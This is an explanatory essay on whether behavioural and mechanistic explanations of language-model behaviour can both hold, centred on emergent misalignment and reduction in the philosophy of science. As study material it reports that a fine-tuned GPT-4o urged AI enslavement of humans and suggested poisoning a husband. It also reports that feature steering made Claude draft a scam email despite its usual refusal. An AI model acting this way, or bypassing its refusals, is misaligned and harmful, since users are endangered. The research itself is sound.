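# Whether behavioural and mechanistic explanations of the same AI behaviour can both be correct

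## Behavioural and mechanistic explanations of a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A behavioural explanation of what a model does uses only its inputs, outputs and training data, which researchers can observe or vary from outside the network. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the first approach to behavioural psychology and the second to neuroscience. Some behaviours have published explanations of both kinds, and researchers disagree about whether both can be correct.

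### How developers make a language model

The core of a language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on lists of numbers. Other numbers, called parameters, determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose good values by hand, so developers start with random values and adjust them, first in a stage called pretraining. The network computes a probability for each word that could come next in a snippet of text, and an algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This happens trillions of times.

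The unit of prediction is in fact the token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. In their textbook van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of "Leiden", which one common scheme cuts into "Lei" and "den". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

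Pretraining increases the logarithm of this quantity across a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a novel, a forum argument or a page of Python. To turn it into an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model write the assistant's next turn. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good answers. Pretraining a commercial model may take months, but fine-tuning an existing model for a new task often takes minutes or hours. Anyone with access to the parameters, or to a company's fine-tuning service, can fine-tune the model again later with their own examples.

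When a user types a question, software splits it into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers; GPT-2, an early model, had twelve or more depending on the version. In each layer, components known as attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "bank" come out differently after "river" than after "savings". A second component then reworks each token's list separately. A layer adds its result to what it received and does not replace it. If h₍ℓ₎ is the list for some token after layer ℓ, and F₍ℓ₎ is the computation in that layer, then

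h₍ℓ₎ = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + F₍ℓ₎(h₍ℓ₋₁₎)

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. They change from one input to the next, while the parameters stay fixed. Because each answer involves a random draw, the same model can answer a question harmlessly one time and alarmingly the next, so researchers usually report misbehaviour as a rate over many samples.

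### Directions, steering and features

Researchers can inspect all of these numbers, but the numbers alone explain very little. A single unit of the network often responds to several unrelated concepts, because models represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers have therefore turned from single units to directions. If we treat a list of activations as a point in a space with one axis for each entry, a direction is a line in that space along which some concept or trait varies.

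Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes one way to find a direction. The researchers pick a trait, such as "evil", and describe it in words. From the description, an automated pipeline generates prompts that draw out evil responses and prompts that draw out ordinary ones. The difference between the activations in the two conditions is the direction for the trait, and researchers can then measure how far along it the activations for any new input lie. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) used stories about characters in various emotional states to find a direction for "afraid" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then gave the model messages from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol and wanted advice, changing only the size of the dose. As the dose rose towards a lethal amount, activity along the "afraid" direction also rose.

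A measurement like this shows only a correlation. To test whether a direction influences the output, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. They replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α reverses the direction. When the Anthropic researchers steered with the "evil" direction, the model began to write about unethical acts, and when they steered with the sycophancy direction, it flattered the user. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect lasts only as long as the intervention. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes in a footnote that steered answers are sometimes incoherent or break off, and that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning.

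In the persona-vector method somebody has to choose the trait beforehand. A sparse autoencoder removes that step. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of many fixed directions d₁, …, d_N:

x ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N

Here b is a constant offset, N is far larger than the length of x, and the coefficients c are zero or positive. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. The penalty forces most coefficients to zero, so only a few directions account for any one input. Each direction is called a feature. Researchers name a feature after training, usually by reading the texts on which its coefficient is highest.

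The best-known example comes from *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024), for which researchers extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge, instead of giving its usual answer that it was an AI model and had no physical form.

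### Kinds of behavioural explanation

The simplest behavioural explanation is a regularity that links inputs to outputs. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet normally refused when a user asked it to write a scam email. "It refused because the request was for a scam" identifies the feature of the input that made the difference, and anyone can test it by changing that feature and leaving the rest alone. But this explanation doesn't tell us why the model has this regularity rather than another.

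A training-data explanation traces the behaviour to what the model was trained on. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Those statements explain the German answers, and one can check this by training again without them.

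A persona explanation describes the character a model is portraying and that character's traits. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining text is full of people, real and invented, and a network that predicts such text well has to be able to simulate them. Fine-tuning then refines one character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to give output y to input x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply y to x. In one of their cases, a model trained on archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. The character links the two, because a speaker who uses the old names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and 38 is a reasonable count for such a speaker.

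Training history is not something a network does, but explanations based on it are grouped with behavioural ones because they don't require access to the network's internals. A researcher can vary the training data, train again and read the new outputs. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, divide their field in the same way, with studies of training settings and personas on the behavioural side and studies of directions on the mechanistic side. Textbook classifications are less helpful. Van Duijn and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the mapping of inputs to outputs, and training data has no obvious place in any of their four categories.

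One drawback of grouping training-data explanations with input-output explanations as behavioural is that they answer different questions. Training can affect a later answer only through the parameters it leaves behind, so a training-data explanation is about how the network came to have its present internal structure, rather than which inputs produce which outputs. Training data are also outside the network but not always open to the public, since companies seldom publish the data behind their commercial models.

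### Kinds of mechanistic explanation

The least detailed mechanistic explanation is that activity along a certain direction in the space of activations makes the behaviour more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues would not call a direction "mechanistic" if researchers had only detected it. They have good reason, because a layer may carry information about a concept that the rest of the network never uses. Steering partly addresses this problem by showing that a feature can influence the output. In the case of the scam emails, Anthropic found a feature that was active when Claude 3 Sonnet read such emails. When researchers turned the feature up far enough, the model stopped refusing to write a scam email and drafted one. The experiment does not show what raises the feature's activity in an ordinary conversation, or what the later layers do with it.

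Filling those gaps requires identifying a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises a study in which Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first formed an internal representation of Texas, then combined it with another, roughly "say a capital", to produce "Austin". To test their circuits, the researchers replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" while the model processed the prompt "the opposite of small is", and it produced "little" instead of "large".

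Researchers hold circuits to two demanding standards. A circuit is faithful if the model still performs the task when they disable everything outside it, and complete if it includes every pathway that the model uses for the task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads whose only function is to identify which of the people named in a sentence is the indirect object.

The most ambitious mechanistic explanation is a full algorithm. It specifies what every relevant part computes, in enough detail that a programmer could implement the procedure without the network. Researchers attribute a small algorithm of this kind to induction heads, pairs of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If the text so far contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, the pair locates the token that followed the earlier A and promotes it as the next token. Full algorithms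 for whole behaviours exist mainly for very small networks with narrow tasks, such as addition modulo a fixed number, the arithmetic of a clock face. For the broad conduct of a chatbot, researchers usually have a direction or two and perhaps part of a circuit, so it is worth asking how much of the mechanism they have found when comparing a mechanistic explanation with a behavioural one.

### The discovery of emergent misalignment

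Researchers have offered nearly every kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues named the effect in February 2025, when they reported that fine-tuning a model on faulty code had made it express a wish to harm people. They use "misaligned" to mean at odds with human values and interests.

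A group centred on the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered the behaviour by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for a simple piece of code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. Nothing in the examples pointed out the flaw. When the researchers later asked the model to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. The alignment score prompted the team to look further. The model refused a request for a napalm recipe, but its answers to innocent questions surprised the team.

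The main evaluation consisted of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. When asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. About 20% of its answers to the selected questions were clearly misaligned, compared with 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. Most of the fine-tuned model's replies were still harmless, so any explanation has to account for why misaligned answers became more likely.

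In a talk on the work, Evans (2025), *Emergent Misalignment*, describes the comparison models that make the experiment informative. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no misalignment, so training on just any code is not enough to cause it. The team also tested a jailbroken model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests yet gave malicious answers to harmless ones, so losing the habit of refusal cannot fully explain its misalignment.

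The most informative control changed only the user's side of the conversation. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but the user had asked for it and given a legitimate reason, such as teaching. After fine-tuning on these examples, the misalignment almost disappeared. The effect therefore depends not just on the insecure code but also on the user having wanted working code and received no warning.

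A crude training-data explanation, on which bad code in the data leads to bad conduct in general, cannot account for the control result. A better one has to treat the user's request as part of the data. The persona explanation can account for the result because, as Marks and colleagues observe, a cooperative assistant would provide insecure code on request, so doing so is no evidence of malice. An explanation in terms of a direction cannot be checked against the control until somebody measures activity along that direction in the control model. If activity had risen there as much as in the misaligned model, that would cast doubt on the explanation.

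Evans tentatively offered his own explanation, which draws on both the data and the persona. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a vulnerability into a novice's code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The training set contains no examples of good behaviour in other contexts, so nothing in it limits the change to code, although in principle the model could become malicious only when it writes code.

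Others have since proposed more precise explanations, including these three. According to the data explanation, from Li and colleagues, fine-tuning changes the model's answers most on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning examples, and harmful answers become rarer as the resemblance falls. Li and colleagues measure resemblance using the model's activations before fine-tuning, so even this explanation is not purely behavioural. According to the persona explanation, the examples are evidence that the Assistant is a malicious character, and the model then portrays that character in conversations about other topics, such as husbands or world government. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes the direction explanation, in which fine-tuning raises the activity of a "toxic persona" feature inside the network, which makes harmful answers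 more likely.

An explanation that cites this feature is different from a persona explanation, even though the feature has "persona" in its name. A persona explanation describes a character that a reader can recognise in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues' feature is a line in activation space, and they chose its name after looking at the texts that activate it most.

The three sentences don't openly contradict each other. They could describe successive steps in one process, in which the examples strengthen the feature and the feature brings out the character. Marks and colleagues see the persona and the internal evidence as supporting each other in roughly this way. Li and colleagues instead present their results as a rebuttal of the persona explanation, and they deny that one general direction accounts for emergent misalignment across different training sets. Their disagreement raises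 the question of whether all three explanations can be true of the same model.

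## Checking that the two explanations answer the same question

The data, persona and direction explanations of emergent misalignment all complete a sentence that begins "the model gave harmful answers because". This shared wording hides differences in what researchers want to know, and two correct answers to different questions can look like a disagreement. The first check is therefore to write down which phenomenon each explanation covers and which alternative outcome it compares that phenomenon with.

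### The contrast in a why-question

According to a well-known story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the exchange in 1981 to show how much a question can leave unstated. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

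The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a general theory on ambiguities of this sort. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he identifies the question Q with three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

The topic, P, is the fact that somebody wants explained. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes P. The relevance relation, R, fixes the kind of reason the questioner is after. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a reason of the kind that R fixes. If Adam ate an apple, the fact that Eve offered him one explains why he ate an apple rather than a pear, but we need his motives to explain why he ate it rather than refusing. The relevance relation can change even when the topic stays the same. A good answer to "Why does the blood circulate?" may mention the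 pumping of the heart or the tissues' need for oxygen, depending on R.

The three parts also show when to reject a question instead of answering it. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that P is true, that every other member of X is false, and that at least one reason of the right kind is true. "Why did the model lie rather than tell the truth?" presupposes that the model lied. If it was only mistaken about the date of a battle, the right response is to correct the question.

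Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that nothing in this theory limits R. If R were a relation of "astral influence", the positions of the planets would explain the time of a person's death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science rules such relations out. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that this reply helps little when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. Interpretability researchers are often in that position. For example, they may agree that a feature is active during a harmful answer but disagree about whether its activity explains the answer.

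We can compare two explanations without settling that dispute. To write down the contrast, we need only assume that our interests determine which question we ask, which even philosophers who reject van Fraassen's theory can accept. The controversy is over his further claim that, once the topic is fixed, interests also help to determine whether something explains it.

An explanation of one contrast may not explain another. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, his taste for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* one evening, but not why he went out. Controlled experiments on language models have the same limitation, because each control supplies one contrast. Insecure code in the training data can explain why the insecure-code model differs from the secure-code model, but not why it differs from the model trained on examples in which users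 asked for insecure code, since the assistant wrote insecure code in both of those training sets.

The topic should be stated as carefully as the contrast. If someone asks why the fine-tuned GPT-4o recommended antifreeze muffins on one attempt but gave harmless advice on the next, the answer is that the model's tokens are sampled at random. The explanations in dispute instead concern the rate of harmful answers, so the stated topic should be that rate.

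### Causes in the past and causes in the present

Biologists have long had to separate different questions that use the word "why". On 25 August one year, a warbler at Ernst Mayr's house in New Hampshire began its migration south. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) distinguished two kinds of cause for such an event. A proximate cause is an immediate influence on the animal, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in its brain. An ultimate cause lies in the history of the species. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains that the warbler left because its ancestors inherited the same behaviour and reproduced successfully. Mayr's ultimate "why" question is also about how the migration came about, but over a much longer period, and the answer doesn't involve purpose.

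Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, quote Mayr's remark that biologists could have avoided many "heated arguments" if they had noticed that one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. They agree with him about bird migration, where a researcher can work out the physiology without knowing which selection pressures favoured it.

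In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen made a finer division, into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, gives their modern names as mechanism, ontogeny (a trait's development within one animal's life), phylogeny (its evolution across generations) and adaptive significance. The first two are proximate questions and the last two are evolutionary. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the four as complementary and holds that many apparent disagreements disappear once the parties see that they are answering different questions.

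Under Tinbergen's scheme, a training-data explanation seems to be proximate rather than "ultimate", even though it concerns the past. Training happens to a single network, as growing up happens to a single bird, so the explanation resembles ontogeny, which is a proximate question. The analogy is imperfect because training also resembles selection, in that an algorithm keeps the parameter changes that improve the network's score. The distinction between mechanism and ontogeny still applies, though Mayr's terms "proximate" and "ultimate" don't separate the two. Steering experiments give evidence about the mechanism of a finished model, while retraining on different data gives evidence about how the model came to be that way.

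Salmon's 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* draws a similar distinction without any biology. An etiological explanation traces the causes that led up to an event, and a constitutive explanation describes the processes that make up the event. The insecure code used to fine-tune GPT-4o belongs to the etiology of its harmful answers. The "toxic persona" feature can belong to either kind of explanation, depending on what we want to explain. Its activity in a middle layer is an earlier cause of the words that came out, but it is also part of the whole computation from prompt to answer. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a feature is "a cause or just part of the process" because they have drawn the boundary of the event differently.

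Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" They think machine learning researchers have spent too much effort on the first question and that a science of AI needs the second. The distinction is useful even to someone who disagrees with that ranking. They also show that two explanations of the same behaviour may answer different questions even when both are based on training data. Data attribution, the search for the training examples most responsible for a behaviour, comes in two versions. In one, researchers imagine reshuffling the data and training again, and ask how much an example would matter to the resulting models. In the other, they hold the actual training run fixed and ask how much the example affected this particular model. The answers can differ because data that a model meets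 late in training influence it more, and reshuffling removes the effect of order. Biderman and colleagues say that published work often confuses the two versions.

A further question is why the network contains this circuit rather than another that would do the same job. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, could explain how the mechanisms found by interpretability researchers develop. Selective neurons, which respond to only one class of output, show why this matters. They seemed promising for understanding what image networks compute, but later experiments showed that they harmed performance. Biderman and colleagues report the later explanation that these neurons were left over from an early stage of training, so it would have been wrong to explain their presence by their usefulness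 to the finished network.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) sets out the best-known scheme for sorting explanations of anything that processes information. It has three levels. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register, one of Marr's own examples. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits, adding the last column first and carrying when the sum passes nine, or it might use binary. At the implementation level, it could be made of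 brass wheels or silicon.

Marr also argued that somebody who wants to understand how birds fly should begin with aerodynamics, not with what feathers are made of. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) extends the example across all three levels. Aerodynamics defines the problem of lift, drag and thrust. Species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, which correspond to algorithms. Muscles, bones and feathers are the implementation. One biologist can explain a gull's flight by lift and another by its breast muscles without contradicting each other.

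Ku and colleagues locate a language model's computational level in its training objective, which is to predict the next token, and use this to explain some odd failures. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the right answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29. When it decoded messages in a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% if the solution was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words. Both tasks have definite answers, so the probability of the answer should not matter. But a system trained to predict text will tend to favour common text, and 30 presumably appears more often than 29. This explains why GPT-4 does better with 30 than with 29, but it does not describe the steps by which the model counts.

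He and colleagues do the same for deception. Computational questions include which aspects of an input determine whether a model will lie, and what "lying" would formally mean for a machine. At the algorithmic level, researchers would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would ask whether those representations are in particular parts of the network or spread throughout it. He and colleagues thought that most interpretability research had addressed implementation, some had begun to address algorithms, and the computational level remained underexplored.

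The levels are harder to separate in a neural network than in a cash register. Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation, along with artificial neurons. But an induction head carries out a procedure for continuing repeated sequences, and the same procedure would run on any make of chip. It could equally be classed as an algorithm, with the implementation level kept for graphics processors, memory and rounding errors. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur this line. Training is also hard to place, because the procedure that adjusts the parameters is an algorithm, but the finished model does not run it when it answers a user. Saying that two explanations are at different levels is therefore a weak defence of their compatibility, since someone who drew the levels differently might put both at the same one.

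*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead sorts explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this scheme to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Temporal scope distinguishes a training run from a finished model, a distinction that Marr's levels leave out.

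Whether two explanations answer the same question depends partly on how widely each is meant to generalise, as Biderman and colleagues illustrate. Researchers who average over models trained from different random starting values treat the details of each one as noise, perhaps without noticing. Work on circuits across model sizes and stages of training has found that the broad mechanism tends to stay the same while the particular neurons in it change. A claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 is therefore about one network, and it doesn't compete with a claim about what networks trained in this way generally do.

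### Four questions about emergent misalignment

We can use these distinctions to separate at least four questions researchers might mean when they ask why fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned.

| Why does this happen… | …rather than this? | Explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fine-tuned on insecure code gives malicious answers | The model fine-tuned on secure code gives none | Training data: the assistant slipped security holes to users who wanted working code |
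| Malice appears in answers about marriage and government | Malice appears only when the model writes code | Persona: the examples suggest a malicious character, who is malicious on any topic |
| The fine-tuned model often answers a prompt harmfully | The same model answers it harmlessly when researchers turn the "toxic persona" feature down | Direction: activity of the feature makes harmful answers more likely |
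| Fine-tuning raised the activity of that feature | Fine-tuning changed only how the model writes code | Training process: each step made the assistant a little more malicious, and no example limited the change to code |

The data answer in the top row and the direction answer in the third are compatible, because the insecure code could have raised the feature's activity, which then produced the harmful answers. A developer needs the data answer to know which examples to remove and the direction answer to know which activations to monitor. Whether the persona explains anything beyond what the feature explains is a separate question, which depends on whether the persona can be reduced to the feature.

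The question about marriage and government has two competing answers. Li and colleagues cite a prompt's resemblance to the fine-tuning examples, while the persona explanation is based on the character. Both are meant to explain why malice appears where it does rather than elsewhere, so they share a topic and a contrast. It is safer to sort explanations by the question they answer than by type, because a reader who put one under "data" and the other under "persona" might conclude that they address different things.

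Li and colleagues also deny that one general direction lies behind emergent misalignment across different training sets. If someone asked why so many different kinds of flawed examples all raise the activity of the same feature, Li and colleagues would reject the presupposition that the examples all do this, rather than offer a competing reason. Experimenters can test the presupposition directly by measuring the feature in models with different training sets, and they should do so before anyone tries to explain it.

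### One name for two phenomena

The check can fail earlier, when the two sides use the same word for different things. For example, two Anthropic papers define "induction head" differently.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. Researchers give the network a random sequence of tokens that contains A followed by B, and later A again. They score each attention head on two measures. Prefix matching is how strongly the head attends from the second A to B. Copying is how much the head raises the score of B as the next token relative to other tokens. A head that scores well on both measures qualifies as an induction head, whatever mechanism it uses.

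*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) defines an induction head by its mechanism. Typically, a head in an earlier layer first adds to each token's list of numbers a record of which token came before it. The induction head then searches these records for the current token, A. It finds B, whose record contains A, and copies B into the prediction. A head that produced the same scores by a different mechanism would not meet this definition.

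"Behavioural" has a narrower sense here than for explanations of a whole model. The definition is behavioural only with respect to the head, since it ignores how the head works. It still relies on access to the network's internals, because the model's answers don't show a head's attention.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) acknowledges the difference. It uses the behavioural definition because analysing the parameters is much harder in large models, and then tries to show that the two definitions coincide in small ones. The overlap is imperfect. Even in very small language models, heads that pass the behavioural test often do other things as well. In one four-layer model, researchers found a head that acted as an induction head and also as an approximate detector of the previous token in the circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions.

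Suppose one researcher disables all the heads that pass the behavioural test, sees in-context learning get worse, and concludes that induction heads explain in-context learning. Another replies that the search-and-copy procedure accounts for only a little of it. Both can be right, because the first removed everything those heads do, including their other functions, while the second means only the search-and-copy procedure. Their evidence could conflict only if they agreed on a definition of "induction head".

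The two explanations would also have to describe the model at the same point in training. The 2022 paper found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, at about the time that in-context learning improves. Biderman and colleagues cite later work in which models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their parameters. Induction heads may therefore explain a model's in-context learning on a task well early in training but poorly by the end.

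The word "misaligned" carries a similar risk. Betley's team called a model misaligned to the extent that it answered their questions harmfully. Other researchers reserve the term for a system that internally represents goals that conflict with human ones. If interpretability researchers found no such goals in the insecure-code model, their finding would not change the measured rate of harmful answers or refute an explanation of that rate. When the internals are poorly understood, a behavioural definition is usually the better place to start. Chemists could agree on which things were burning long before they abandoned the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. But a behavioural definition may group together cases with quite different mechanisms, and an explanation that fits one of them may then fail for the rest.

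### When answers to different questions conflict

Two explanations may pass the check, with clear topics and different questions, and still be incompatible, because an answer to one question can imply something about another. He et al. treat consistency between Marr's levels as a requirement. What a system computes narrows down the algorithms it could be using, and what its parts can do limits the functions it could compute. If a cash register adds correctly, a mechanic who reports that its wheels ignore every second item is wrong, even though addition and wheels belong to different levels.

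GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 is a similar case. Suppose someone claimed to have found an exact letter counter inside the model that passed its result straight to the output. That would be a claim about an algorithm, whereas Ku and colleagues explain the errors by the training objective. But an exact counter would do as well with 29 as with 30, and GPT-4 does not. Either the counter isn't exact, or some later step pulls the result towards common numbers. The behavioural evidence would show that the mechanistic explanation had to be revised, without anyone having to examine the network's internals.

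Behavioural explanations often contain claims about a model's internals that are easy to miss, and "pattern matching" is a well-known example. Ku and colleagues make such a claim openly. Models that process both images and text sometimes attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, much as a person might misremember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. The researchers infer from these errors that the models process several objects in parallel and represent them with shared features. Their evidence is entirely behavioural, but because the conclusion is about the models' internals, a study of the activations could show it to be false.

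Marr's levels have also been used to reconcile the two sides of an older dispute, over whether minds and neural networks work with symbols. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, propose that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problem at Marr's computational level, while neural networks show how a mind or machine approximates the solution at the algorithmic level. Assigning the two theories to different levels produces a hypothesis about how they fit together, which Griffiths and colleagues do not regard as proved. A network might turn out to implement a traditional symbolic system, or it might work so differently that symbols have no place in a theory of it. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between, and they want better interpretability tools and a clearer philosophical account of when one system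 implements another.

Laland and colleagues accept Mayr's distinction for migration but not for the peacock's tail. Peahens' preferences drive the evolution of the tail and evolve along with it. A peahen's choice of mate is a proximate matter, shaped partly by her own development, but it is also the source of selection on males, so the ultimate explanation has to include the proximate one. The same problem has complicated a debate about human cooperation. Stuart West and colleagues accused their opponents of confusing "how" with "why" for citing imitation and teaching in an evolutionary explanation. The opponents were claiming that culture changes the selection pressures people face, so objecting that they had answered a different question assumed that this claim was wrong.

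Something similar can happen with language models. When developers fine-tune a model on a fixed set of examples, the data come first and the mechanism follows, as with the warbler. But in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters, so the model's current mechanism helps determine what it learns from next. If the model never uses a certain strategy, rewards can't strengthen it. Explaining such a model's behaviour by its training data therefore depends on claims about what the network was disposed to do at each stage, and a mistake about the mechanism can make that explanation wrong too.

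## Deciding whether a mechanism makes the behavioural explanation redundant

Two explanations can both be correct, and consistent with each other, while one of them is unnecessary. Suppose GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code portrays a malicious character, and its "toxic persona" feature is highly active whenever it does so. A sceptic could accept both claims and add that the feature produces the harmful answers by itself, so the character is only a convenient way to describe them. Philosophers have had similar arguments about minds and brains since the 1950s. Some expect science to derive psychological explanations from physical ones. Others argue that physical causes are enough to produce behaviour, so mental causes contribute nothing. The weakness of the second argument is that it would apply to any network, whereas the first depends on what researchers find in a particular one.

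### Deriving one theory from another

The philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961), in *The Structure of Science*, treated reduction as a kind of explanation in which scientists deduce the laws of one theory from another. His main example starts from a law that experimenters had established for gases:

pV = kT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume and T its absolute temperature, and k is a constant for a given amount of gas. The kinetic theory of gases doesn't mention temperature. It treats the gas as N tiny, perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws and keep striking the walls of the container. The pressure is the average push of these collisions. With a statistical assumption about where the balls are and how fast they move, a physicist can calculate that

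pV = ⅔NE

where E is the mean kinetic energy of a ball. Both equations give a value for pV, so the gas law follows if we also assume that

⅔NE = kT

Philosophers call such an assumption a bridge law. The deduction needs one because "temperature" appears in the gas law but not in mechanics. Nagel therefore set two formal conditions. Connectability requires that any term of the higher-level laws missing from the lower-level theory be linked to a term in that theory. Derivability requires that the higher-level laws follow from the lower-level theory and those links.

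Nagel argued that the link between temperature and molecular energy is not part of what the words mean, since people who say that their milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules. He thought the link could be either a stipulation or a factual hypothesis that might turn out false, depending on how a textbook sets out the theory. If physicists can also work out the energy of the molecules from other data, such as the viscosity of the gas, they can test the link against a thermometer.

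Even if scientists now define temperature as molecular energy, they still need a further assumption to derive the original gas law. Nagel called the appeal to this definition "double talk", because under it the physicist derives a sentence that looks like the gas law but means something else.

Researchers could make this mistake with the "toxic persona" feature by defining a malicious persona as high activity of the feature. This would give them a link immediately, but it would not reduce the persona explanation, which is about a character that readers can recognise in the model's answers. To establish the link as a fact, they would need independent ratings of the character in many transcripts that rise and fall with the feature's activity. Derivability would be harder to achieve. Somebody would have to deduce from the feature's activity and the computations in later layers that the model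 suggests antifreeze muffins to an unhappy wife yet refuses to give out a recipe for napalm. Steering shows that the feature influences harmful answers, but it does not provide that deduction.

Nagel also thought that a reduction should do more than let us deduce one law. The kinetic theory connected many laws that had seemed unrelated and helped physicists correct them for gases in less ideal conditions. If it had yielded only the gas law, physicists would have been unimpressed, because they would have had no other reason to accept the bridge law. A link between persona and feature that fitted only the eight questions of the original evaluation would be similarly unimpressive.

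Even the textbook example of reduction has critics. Paul Needham argues that the temperature of a gas does not reduce to the average energy of its molecules once the lower-level theory includes every condition the deduction needs.

A successful reduction would not show that the higher-level explanation was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out that reductionists usually believe the things they reduce are real. If thoughts reduce to real brain states, then thoughts are real too. Demonic possession, by contrast, was rejected rather than reduced, because the theory of mental illness that replaced it does not include demons. A reader told that a persona "is really just a direction" should therefore ask whether the speaker means that the persona reduces to the direction or that there is no persona. If the persona reduces to the direction as temperature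 does to molecular energy, the persona explanation remains true and engineers can keep using it.

### The same pattern from different mechanisms

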